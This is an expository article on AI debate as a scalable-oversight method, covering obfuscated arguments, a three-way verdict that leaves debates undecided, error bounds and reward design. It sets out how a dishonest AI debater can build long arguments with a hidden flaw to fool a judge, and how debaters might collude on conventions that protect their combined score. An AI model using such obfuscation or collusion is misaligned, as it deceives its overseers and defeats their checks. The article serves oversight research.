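# Undecided outcomes in AI debate as a defence against obfuscated arguments

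## Debate between AI systems and the problem of obfuscated arguments

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue before a judge, usually a person, who has less time or ability than they do and decides which of them is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a training method. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good outputs, but a person who cannot tell a good output from a bad one will reward whatever looks good. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and debate is one of the main proposals for dealing with it.

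In the original version of debate, the judge has to name a winner. An undecided outcome (⊥ in formulas) is a third result, in which the judge rules for neither side. It is of interest because debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are arguments for a false claim in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can feasibly find it. One defence is to leave the debate undecided unless a debater makes a complete case, meaning an argument that meets a set standard for establishing the claim. An argument then cannot win merely because nobody refuted it. Few publications analyse an explicit three-way verdict. Most of the relevant mathematics concerns protocols that give a weak argument no reward, or a loss, which is similar to abstention but not the same.

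### The debate game

A debate protocol is the set of rules for such a game. In Irving and colleagues' version, two debaters each answer a question, possibly with the same answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of one system compete against each other, as the strongest Go programs were trained. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate, and the hope is that it has learned to answer honestly.

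Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth and expose the opponent's mistakes.

One of their examples is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The full case for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints that is far too large to read, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters play well,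 the result at the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues consider a debate about how many primes lie below some large number, and a smaller version shows the saving. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must split the range in two and give a count for each half, and since her counts must add up to seven, at least one of them is wrong. She says there are four primes below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is wrong. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again, claiming two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the range from 8 to 11. Two more rounds bring them to her claim that 9 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 times 3.

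Four rounds covered sixteen numbers, and n rounds cover 2^n. A judge who can add, subtract and test a single number for primality can therefore settle a count far too long for the judge to carry out. Irving and colleagues proved that when both sides play optimally, debate lets a judge limited to fast computations settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. In the theorem he always does, because the proof doesn't limit the debaters' computing power. A real debater would have to compute the count for each half, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers.

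### Completeness and soundness

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest debater can get a true claim accepted, and soundness is the guarantee that the judge will not accept a false claim, except with small probability. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice can always win when the claim is correct by breaking it down honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. If the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, regardless of Alice's strategy.

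*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false claim with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, but the honest debater must win within a fixed time budget, which is the requirement that is hard to meet.

The prime-counting game illustrates both guarantees. If Alice says six and counts truthfully, every branch Bob can choose ends at a correct number, so the judge always accepts and c = 1. If she says seven and Bob knows the counts, he chooses the false count at every split, so the judge never accepts and s = 0. Now suppose that Bob has seen the correct total in a published table but cannot count the primes in a range himself. He knows that seven is wrong, but at each split Alice gives one correct count and one false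 one, and he has to guess which is false. He guesses correctly at all four splits with probability (1/2)^4, or 1/16, so the judge accepts the wrong total fifteen times out of sixteen. The game is still complete but no longer sound.

### Obfuscated arguments and RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. They had been running debates between people on physics questions and had fixed several other problems with the rules, but could not fix this one.

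Barnes and Christiano describe an obfuscated argument as one that is invalid because of a few flawed steps, but has so many steps that nobody is likely to find a flaw by working through it naively. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the flaw is, so the honest debater can at best reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility years earlier, when they pointed out that best play might be computationally out of reach. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people debating in ordinary language can often build such arguments and make them resemble honest play.

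Later papers continue to discuss the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could fail to give the result that expanding every branch would give. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the honest side facing such an argument can do no better than guess at random.

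Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes, and nobody is known to have factored it. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors other than itself. A fast primality test answers this. The Miller-Rabin test, for instance, checks whether the number violates a relation that every prime satisfies. A violation shows that the number is composite without producing a factor. Both debaters can therefore be confident within moments that factors exist, though neither can name one.

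The honest debater reports that a primality test T classifies RSA-2048 as composite, and proves T reliable in two steps: a lemma L is true, and L implies that T always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also argues in two steps, claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. They choose X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the two steps are about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false but cannot tell which. A debater who could always tell which side of X held a factor could keep narrowing the range until only the factor was left, and would have factored RSA-2048.

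The dishonest debater can keep doing this for as long as the debate lasts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Alice divides the whole range into many intervals, claims that none contains a factor, and divides again whichever interval Bob picks. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, points out that at most two of the intervals can contain a factor. If Alice uses a million intervals, at least 999,998 of her claims are true.

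She can also make Bob's complaint about his own primality proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that she does not know which. If both debaters keep expanding their steps, each argument comes down to a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat a debate. A proof about a primality test and a list of claims about factors look nothing alike, so the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes would be much easier to find in the proof, and that failing to find any is therefore evidence for the proof but not for the list. A reader of their post asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest proof, which seems a fair objection for a proof of ordinary length. The example shows how a debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to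 point to the error, but it leaves open whether a judge could learn to recognise such arguments by their form.

### One false step among 2^k

The appendix to the same post gives a construction that does not use factors or intervals. A dishonest debater wants to establish a false claim F. They choose a proposition A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and they offer two steps that together imply F: A, and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). In formal logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false when A is true and true when A is false. Exactly one of the two steps is therefore wrong, and as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to be the wrong one.

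To defend A, the debater picks another even-odds proposition B and offers B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, they pick a proposition C and offer C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are now four steps at the bottom of the argument, and one of them is false in every case:

| What is true | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
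| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent of one another, each row has probability one quarter.

The debater defends A with the steps B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. An implication with a true conclusion is always true, so both steps are true whenever A is. If the debater instead used the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, they could end up supporting a true A with a false B, and flaws would start to multiply.

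The same move works on any claim P. It supports P with two steps, Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P, where Q is a new proposition that is equally likely to be true or false. If P is true, both steps are true. If P is false, exactly one step is false, the first if Q is true and the second if Q is false. Applying the move to every step at each level doubles the number of steps, so after k levels the tree has 2^k leaves (the steps at the bottom). If P is false, exactly one leaf is false, because a true step has only true steps beneath it and a false step has one true and one false step directly beneath it. The position of the false leaf depends on k coin tosses, so every leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

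At k = 10 there are 1,024 leaves, so checking one at random finds the flaw with probability 1/1024, or just under 0.1%. An honest debater who picks a branch at random in each round has the same chance, because all ten guesses must be correct. At k = 20 the chance is below one in a million.

In a recursive debate, the dishonest debater supplies only the two steps beneath whichever claim comes up next, so they write only ten pairs of steps for a tree of ten levels. An opponent who wants to be sure of finding the flaw may have to examine all 1,024 leaves.

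Actual arguments do not consist of nested implications. The construction also does not show that the judge could check the leaves. If two capable debaters cannot decide A or B, a weaker judge may not be able to decide B ⇒ A either. (This is not a problem with RSA-2048, because anyone with a computer can search a small enough interval for factors.) Barnes and Christiano therefore also give an informal recipe. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim related to the question that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and should sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected enough relevant falsehoods,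 which they may assume, to defend a false conclusion easily.

### What the judge sees

An honest debater could instead make a long argument that is entirely correct, with a thousand steps, where an error in any one would invalidate the conclusion. The dishonest opponent says that there is a flaw somewhere but that they cannot locate it. In both debates, the judge hears one side present a complicated argument and say that it probably has no flaw, while the other side says that it has one somewhere. The honest debater is the one defending the argument in this debate and the one objecting to it in the other.

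Spot checks hardly help, because every step of a correct argument passes and so does almost every step of an obfuscated one. Suppose a judge initially thinks the two cases are equally likely and checks ten of 1,024 leaves. A correct argument is certain to pass all ten checks, and an obfuscated argument with one flawed leaf passes them with probability 1014/1024, about 99%. After ten clean checks, the judge should put the probability that the argument is correct at 50.2%. Even after 512 clean checks, half of the tree, that probability is only two thirds.

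Barnes and Christiano looked for other features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The dishonest debater does not believe the claim for the reasons in the argument, but honest debaters also have to argue differently from how they reasoned, since experts often rely on intuitions and shortcuts that they cannot use in front of a layperson. Like obfuscated arguments, honest arguments can be long and depend on every step.

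The honest debater could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that any flaw in their own long argument would have been found. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to point one out as evidence that there was none. As Barnes and Christiano define the problem, the honest debater cannot do this. A flaw might not have been found, or the honest debater may not know whether it would have been. The debater may also know from having seen many similar problems, but have no way to convey that experience in a debate.

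It is not certain how common such arguments are. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter noted that an obfuscated argument has a rather constrained structure, because it has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be hard in other subjects. Perhaps a judge could recognise which subjects make it hard, and so learn where to be on guard. This is a conjecture, and neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues rely on it in their later protocols.

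Barnes and Christiano drew a more pessimistic conclusion. A judge can trust an argument only if random checks would turn up a flaw when the argument is wrong. This requires the argument to be either small or robust, meaning that it takes many flaws to bring it down. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that stands if most of the published papers in a field support it. Unlike a claim that needs every paper to be right, it can survive a fair number of bad papers if the support is broad. The remaining possibility is to have the debaters write out the whole argument for a checker to read, which limits debate to arguments that the debaters have the resources to write out (the complexity class MA).

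### The two errors of a forced verdict

A judge who has to name a winner in these cases could use the rule that an argument wins if nobody refutes it. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original proposal was that the judge could take one debater's inability to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position. That inference is sound when the debaters are optimal, but obfuscated arguments can lead the judge to accept false claims. If the judge examines one random leaf in each debate, the ten-level argument above wins 1,023 debates out of 1,024. Because the verdict is also the reward in training, developers who used this rule would teach their systems to obfuscate.

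Under the opposite rule, the debater with the long argument loses unless the judge feels sure that it has no flaw. This stops obfuscated arguments, but it also stops long correct ones. Any opponent can claim without penalty that there is a flaw somewhere, and a cautious judge will have reason to doubt the argument. A judge who is 99% confident of each step in a chain of a hundred, and treats the possible errors as independent, should be only about 37% confident of the whole. Since the judge has only two verdicts available, rejecting a correct argument means recording its true conclusion as false.

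Whether this second error is safe depends on the claim under debate. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rejects true and false arguments alike when their conclusions depend too heavily on small errors in their steps, which they describe as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when the claim is that a piece of code is safe to run, but if the claim is that the code contains a backdoor, rejecting it clears the code. Irving and colleagues wrote that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," but a judge who marks a true claim false has not admitted ignorance.

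A compromise between the rules does not help either. Suppose the judge accepts, with probability a, any long argument that has passed ten spot checks. Correct arguments then succeed with probability a, and obfuscated arguments of 1,024 leaves succeed with probability 0.99a. Under the earlier definition, c and s are therefore within one percentage point of each other for any value of a, and only more checking can widen the gap.

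The rules also lead to inconsistent answers to the same question. Suppose one debater argues at great length that a claim is true, and in a second debate another argues at equal length that it is false. Neither opponent can find a flaw. The judge accepts both the claim and its negation if unrefuted arguments win, and rejects both if doubt wins. Either way, the result depends on which side had to make the argument, and a judge with only two verdicts cannot record that the question is still open.

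## How a debate can end without a decision, and what that guarantees

A judge who may answer yes, no or ⊥ can leave a question undecided by answering ⊥. The rule for when to answer ⊥ is easiest to state if each claim has two debates, so that neither side can win just because the other has failed.

### Two debates about one claim

Take the claim that a piece of code contains a backdoor, and call it x. In one debate Alice has to establish x, and Bob attacks her case. In the other Bob has to establish not-x, that the code contains no backdoor, and Alice attacks his. The judge rules on each debate separately, and only on whether the debater with the burden of proof has made a complete case. The two rulings together give the verdict:

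| Does Alice establish x? | Does Bob establish not-x? | Verdict on x |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | ⊥ |
| Yes | Yes | ⊥ (the judge has accepted a false claim) |

Alice's failure to show that the code has a backdoor does not establish that it has none, so Bob must make his own case for that. If the judge accepts both cases, at least one of them has convinced the judge of a false claim, because the code cannot both have a backdoor and not have one. The result doesn't show which claim is false, so ⊥ (undecided) is the only safe verdict.

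A single debate could also produce one of three verdicts. In the debate game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, Alice answers yes or no and then defends her answer. A judge could adopt her answer if she wins and return ⊥ if she loses. This takes half as many debates. But if Alice picks the wrong side, the question stays open even when Bob could have proved the right answer, and the judge can never detect a contradiction between two accepted cases.

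Two debates can settle a question either way only if each answer, when correct, has a proof that someone can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concentrate on such questions. For other questions, one answer is harder to prove than the other. If the question is whether some code contains a backdoor, Alice can prove that it does by pointing to the backdoor and giving an input that triggers it, but Bob has to account for all of the code to prove that it doesn't. If clean code has no proof of manageable length, the judge will always return ⊥ on it, and the only correct decision the two debates can reach is "yes".

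### The error bound

Suppose that in each debate the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most ε. If x is true, the only wrong verdict is "no". The judge gives it only when Bob establishes not-x and Alice fails to establish x, so:

P(wrong verdict) = P(Bob succeeds and Alice fails) ≤ P(Bob succeeds) ≤ ε

If x is false, the same argument works with the names exchanged. Either way, the probability of a wrong decision is at most ε rather than 2ε, because only one of the two debates is about a false claim. The debates don't have to be independent. The derivation doesn't use the probability that the honest debater succeeds, so the bound holds even without completeness.

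A contradiction, in which both sides establish their claims, also requires the judge to accept a false claim, so the probabilities of a wrong verdict and of a contradiction add up to at most ε. Developers can therefore test the judge without an answer key. If 5% of a large sample of questions end in contradiction, the judge is accepting false claims on at least 5% of them, even if the theory predicted a lower rate. A low rate of contradictions is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because accepting a false claim produces a contradiction only when the other side also establishes the true one.

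A judge who has to choose between yes and no can make many more errors. Suppose honest debaters can establish 400 of 1,000 true claims, and ε is 1%. A judge who can also leave claims undecided wrongly answers "no" to at most ten of them on average, and leaves nearly 600 open. A judge who has to answer, and who treats every claim that Alice fails to establish as false, gets about 600 wrong. Tossing a coin for the open claims still gives about 300 errors. When the judge has to answer, the error rate depends mainly on completeness, the guarantee that obfuscated arguments make hard to get.

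The verifier in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* outputs 1 if a debater has convinced it that the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 can therefore mean either that the claim is false or that it is true but nobody managed to prove it. This ambiguity causes no trouble in the paper's basic protocol, because the honest debater can always win. Without that guarantee, 0 may mean only that the claim was too hard to prove.

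The bound limits wrong decisions as a share of all questions, but an overseer who acts on decided debates will care about wrong decisions as a share of those debates. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions the judge decides 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and leaves the rest undecided. The error rate is 1%, which meets a bound of 1%, but one decision in six is wrong. So although the bound doesn't require completeness, how reliable a decision is does depend on how often honest debaters succeed. Even a judge who returns ⊥ to every question satisfies the bound, with ε = 0. A useful protocol therefore also needs resolving power, meaning that it reaches correct decisions on a wide range of questions within the debaters' and the judge's resources.

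It also matters whether ε applies to every question or only on average. Li and colleagues prove soundness for each claim separately, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove it on average over a distribution of questions. An average guarantee would allow a judge with ε = 1% to be wrong every time on the same 1% of questions. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points to this problem in its research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced AI model can control which questions they fall on. The judge could then be wrong about the backdoor even though its average error is low.

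In these theorems, a "false claim" is one that the judge would reject given unlimited time. The theorists model the judge as a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers simple questions and is correct by definition. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as always rating claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Irving replied that debate speeds up a large computation that could in principle be done in full by following every branch. Systematic bias can make that full computation unsafe even without debate. The two-debate rule offers no general protection against this. A bias in favour of reassuring claims would make it easier for Bob to establish that the code is clean and harder for Alice to establish that it isn't.

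### Why permission to abstain is not enough

Letting the judge return ⊥ doesn't stop obfuscated arguments unless the judge also has a demanding standard for a complete case. Suppose x is false, and Alice supports it with an obfuscated argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. If the judge may return ⊥ but still accepts any unrefuted argument after checking one random step, Alice establishes x as often as she would win under a forced verdict.

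The outcome then depends on whether Bob can argue for not-x. If he has a long, correct argument, Alice cannot refute it either, and the judge returns ⊥ because the two arguments contradict each other. If he knows that x is false from experience that he cannot explain to a layperson, he cannot make a case, and the judge answers "yes". This judge is therefore fooled exactly when the honest side has no argument to present, and contradictions leave other hard questions undecided.

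To get ε down to 1% against an argument with one flaw in 1,024 steps, the judge would have to check 1,014 of them. But suppose the conclusion is robust, so that it can be false only if at least 5% of the steps are false. Then 90 random checks are enough for an argument of any length, because the probability that all of them miss the false steps is 0.95^90, or just under 1%.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use robustness in this way with one AI system and no opponent. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when at most a small fraction of the answers from human judgment are wrong. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In one of their protocols, the AI system first sends checksums, short summaries that its answers have to match, so that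 it can't change the answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check.

If the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can avoid this for all computations. Chen and colleagues therefore have the same two options as a debate judge, who can accept arguments small enough to check or robust enough to sample. The later debate protocols use a related property, stability, as their standard.

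A standard can also rely on the opponent to find the flaws, but then its reliability depends on the opponent's ability. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, another reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger or very different, he expected her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against. The value of ε then depends on how well matched the debaters are, as well as on the rules.

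### Where the idea comes from

The three-way verdict does not seem to have a single origin. The closest thing to a proposal is a talk by Bowman (2023), *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, about work with collaborators at New York University and Anthropic. In the setup it describes, a human judge has to choose between two answers to a question, and one AI debater argues for each. The debaters back their factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as links to scientific papers or code the judge can run. The debaters' rewards depend on the level of confidence the judge reports.

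Bowman wanted judges to report high confidence only when a debater had given them a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. A judge might think that debater A had been clear and cooperative and had answered all of B's points, and still report 50–50 because A had not made a comprehensive case. Bowman described this as favouring "precision over recall", where precision is the share of decided debates that the judge gets right and recall is the share of all questions that end in a correct decision. He was content for many debates to stay unresolved as long as the resolved ones were right.

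This is close to ⊥, but Bowman's judge has one debate and a sliding scale of confidence, and Bowman gave no error bound. He described two partly redundant safeguards, the high bar for a decision and the opposing debater, and didn't want to rely on either alone. Relying only on the high bar would require human reasoning to be close to infallible. An audience member asked what would happen if both AI systems were missing the right theory, so that A's argument looked right and B found no reply. Bowman said the judge has to check everything, including the sources and the logic, and that a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof". He acknowledged that this would make debates long and expensive, and that they would not work for every question.

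His figures suggest that ε would not be small for a careful human judge. In a study lasting several months, with people as debaters and judges, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. This is a share of all questions, so it is the kind of error that ε limits, although the study did not use the two-debate protocol.

In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said she had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a problem only for completeness. The 2020 post described the problem as telling certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. It did not claim that soundness couldn't be achieved by "just ignoring any arguments that are plausibly obfuscated."

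A judge who ignores such arguments refuses any case that could be obfuscated, including honest ones that look the same. Under the two-debate rule, these refusals lead to ⊥ unless the other side makes a complete case. Barnes did not recommend this as a solution. She thought soundness was the easy part and did not think prover-estimator debate solved the examples in the 2020 post. She would prefer a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would be able to locate a flaw in an argument, if there was one. The judge could then also accept some long and fragile arguments.

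Brown-Cohen and Irving make a similar division in the post, writing that their stability assumption is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Their protocol gives the prover little or no reward for an unstable argument. It does not return ⊥, so reading that result as "not established" is an added interpretation. This interpretation is reasonable for the error bound, which only requires the judge to refuse false cases, but it doesn't show how the debaters would behave if ⊥ had its own payoff.

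Two works on the theory of debate already use the symbol ⊥ with other meanings. In the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, it means "I don't know" as an answer to a single query. In Li and colleagues' protocol, it marks a decomposition (a set of subclaims offered in support of a claim) that fails the agreed rules. The rules may reject a decomposition that is correct but hard to verify, as long as they accept most of the obviously valid ones. A debater who offers a decomposition that fails loses immediately, so ⊥ is never the outcome of the debate.

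According to UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, current theorems give no guarantee for problems that have no perfect answer, and a debate about one "could output anything". A judge using the three-way rule could return ⊥ on these problems, provided that soundness extended to them. As an alternative to abstention, the agenda lists as an open problem how to define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a debate would return the model's genuine best guess. A best guess would give an overseer more information than ⊥, but the overseer would have to trust that it was genuine, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that.

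### Who can leave a debate undecided

In Bowman's version, a debate ends undecided when the judge isn't confident enough to decide it. This requires the judge to distinguish the quality of the case from the quality of the performance, and to know how reliable their judgment is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists as one aim a judge who is calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes. A judge is calibrated if the claims they hold with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time. If such a judge decides only at 99% confidence or above, at most 1% of the decided verdicts are wrong. This limits the error rate among decided debates, so it is more useful than the bound derived from soundness.

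It is also easier to break. Suppose 99 out of every 100 long arguments in a judge's training were correct and one was obfuscated, and that the two kinds look alike. The judge correctly learns to be 99% confident in long arguments that pass a few checks. But debaters rewarded for winning will learn to produce more obfuscated arguments. Once these make up half of the total, the judge is still 99% confident but wrong half the time. Feedback would correct this on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

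A judge's caution also hurts honest debaters badly. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of honest arguments for their physics questions, and each tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. To favour the honest answer at the bottom of a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who was honest about their doubts would have left those questions undecided.

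The opponent can also block a decision by showing that the case is fragile. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can win by demonstrating that small errors in the subclaims could reverse Alice's conclusion. The judge needs an agreed rule for how the subclaims combine and a way to verify Bob's calculation, but doesn't have to know whether any subclaim is true. This is much less demanding than having calibrated confidence in a whole argument, but it works only where such a rule exists. Bob must also be able to prove his objection, or he could freely block every long case. Li and colleagues count a successful objection as a loss for Alice. Under the two-debate rule, it would mean only that she had not established x, and Bob would still have to establish not-x to get a decision.

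Finally, a debate can stop before it reaches a claim the judge can assess. Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this when the choice of the next branch alternated at random between the debaters. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question whenever they had control, and the debate might never reach anything the judge understood. Under their remedy, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one is willing, that debater chooses the next branch. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

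Under their rules, the winner of the last round wins the debate, so stopping early still produces a winner. To return ⊥ instead, the judge would only have to recognise that they couldn't assess the last claim. That would be easier for the judge than the other two methods, but it gives the debaters more power. A losing debater can turn a likely defeat into ⊥ by being vague or by keeping the discussion on claims the judge can't assess.

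A protocol could use all of these grounds for abstaining. Each one lets the judge refuse more cases, which cannot raise the probability of accepting a false claim, so the bound of ε still holds. A dishonest debater can exploit these grounds to leave a true claim undecided, but not to push the error rate above ε.

### RSA-2048 under the rule

The RSA-2048 question shows how the rule treats a complete case and an incomplete one. Let x be the true claim that RSA-2048 is composite. The honest debater has to establish x, and the dishonest debater has to establish that the number is prime. The judge wants ε to be at most 1%.

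Suppose first that the honest debater has a short proof that RSA-2048 is not prime, based on Fermat's little theorem. By that theorem, if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2^14 (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The honest debater does the same calculation for RSA-2048, reports a remainder other than 1, and gives the textbook proof of the theorem, which takes less than a page. The judge reads the proof and repeats the calculation on their own computer, and every step passes, so the case is complete.

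The dishonest debater claims that no interval contains a factor. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so they only have to cover the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, which is about 1.6 × 10^308. Even if the judge's computer could search a trillion numbers at a time, there would be more than 10^296 intervals. One of them contains the smaller factor, and random checks have essentially no chance of finding it. The judge refuses the dishonest debater's case, and since only the honest debater has succeeded, the verdict is that RSA-2048 is composite.

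Now suppose the only available proof that the test is reliable has 100,000 steps, which must all be right, and the judge has time to check 1,000. All 1,000 pass, but an argument with one false step among 100,000 would also pass 1,000 random checks 99% of the time. A judge who accepted cases on this evidence would accept nearly every obfuscated argument of the same length, so ε would be close to 99%. The judge has to refuse the honest case. The case for primality fails as before, so the verdict is ⊥, although both debaters know that the number is composite.

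The honest debater could still point out that mathematicians have studied the proof for years and would have noticed a mistake. If the judge accepts this as completing the case, the true claim wins. But ε then depends on how often false claims can be supported by an equally convincing argument, and Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

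## How undecided debates are scored, and how debaters respond

Developers train debaters with rewards, so a protocol that allows an undecided outcome (⊥) must assign it a reward. The size of that reward affects whether a debater without a complete case accepts ⊥, risks making a false argument, or tries to stop the other side from winning.

### What an undecided debate pays

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each debater gets v when the judge returns ⊥:

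| Verdict on x | Alice (argues for x) | Bob (argues for not-x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ⊥ | v | v | 2v |

The game stays zero-sum, like the original game of Irving and colleagues, only if v = 0. Splitting a prize equally is equivalent to setting v = 0, because ⊥ is then worth halfway between a win and a loss. Giving neither debater anything may not be equivalent. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, then a debater who earns 0 for ⊥ does as badly as by losing, which is v = −1 on the scale in the table.

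Kovarik (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, argues that penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate would very likely break debate as a safety method, even though it might seem a good way to make them argue clearly. In Kovarik's example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater has an incentive to point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but to keep quiet if both sides lose when the judge is confused.

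The example holds only for some debates. Suppose the debater starts with an even chance of winning, and pointing out the flaw has a 10% chance of confusing the judge but otherwise raises the chance of winning to 55%. If confusion leads to a draw worth 0, pointing out the flaw raises the debater's average payoff from 0 to 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09. If each side instead gets −1 when the judge is confused, the average payoff is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so silence is slightly better. At v = −0.5 the payoff is 0.04, so the debater should point out the flaw. A debater who starts with less than a 45% chance and gains the same five percentage points should point it out even if confusion counts as a loss.

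Kovarik worries more broadly that any departure from fully opposed rewards gives the debaters a reason to protect their combined score instead of exposing flaws. At v = −0.5, two evenly matched debaters who expect ⊥ could each average 0 instead of −0.5 by adopting a convention that whoever speaks first wins. Debaters that are copies of one model might find such conventions easily. If the judge relied on the opponent to find flaws, the verdicts would then look decisive but have nothing to do with the truth. With a positive v, both debaters would prefer ⊥ to an even contest, so neither would have much reason to complete a case.

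### When a gamble beats a draw

Take a debater who has no complete case. They can accept ⊥ and get v, or present an obfuscated argument that the judge accepts with probability p. If the judge rejects it, they lose. The gamble pays when:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) > v, which simplifies to p > (1 + v)/2

The threshold is 0.5 at v = 0 and 0.25 at v = −0.5. At v = −1, any chance of success is worth taking. Penalising undecided debates therefore encourages the arguments that ⊥ is supposed to keep out. (This calculation is an illustration, not a published result.)

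The payoff v for a draw can't make up for a weak standard of proof. An argument with one false step in 1,024 passes ten random checks about 99% of the time, so only a v of about 0.98 or more would deter a debater from trying it. If the standard keeps the chance of success p down to 1%, a draw is better than gambling at any v above −0.98. The choice of v matters mostly between these extremes. For example, a debater with a 30% chance of success would accept a draw at v = 0 but gamble at v = −0.5.

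The formula also applies only if a failed argument loses, which often isn't true under the two-debate rule. When Bob has no case either, Alice gets 1 if her false argument succeeds and v if it fails, so she has nothing to lose by trying. To deter her, the rules would have to penalise failed arguments. With v = 0 and a penalty of f, trying is worthwhile when p > f/(1 + f). A penalty of 1 restores the threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 0.25 sets it at 0.2.

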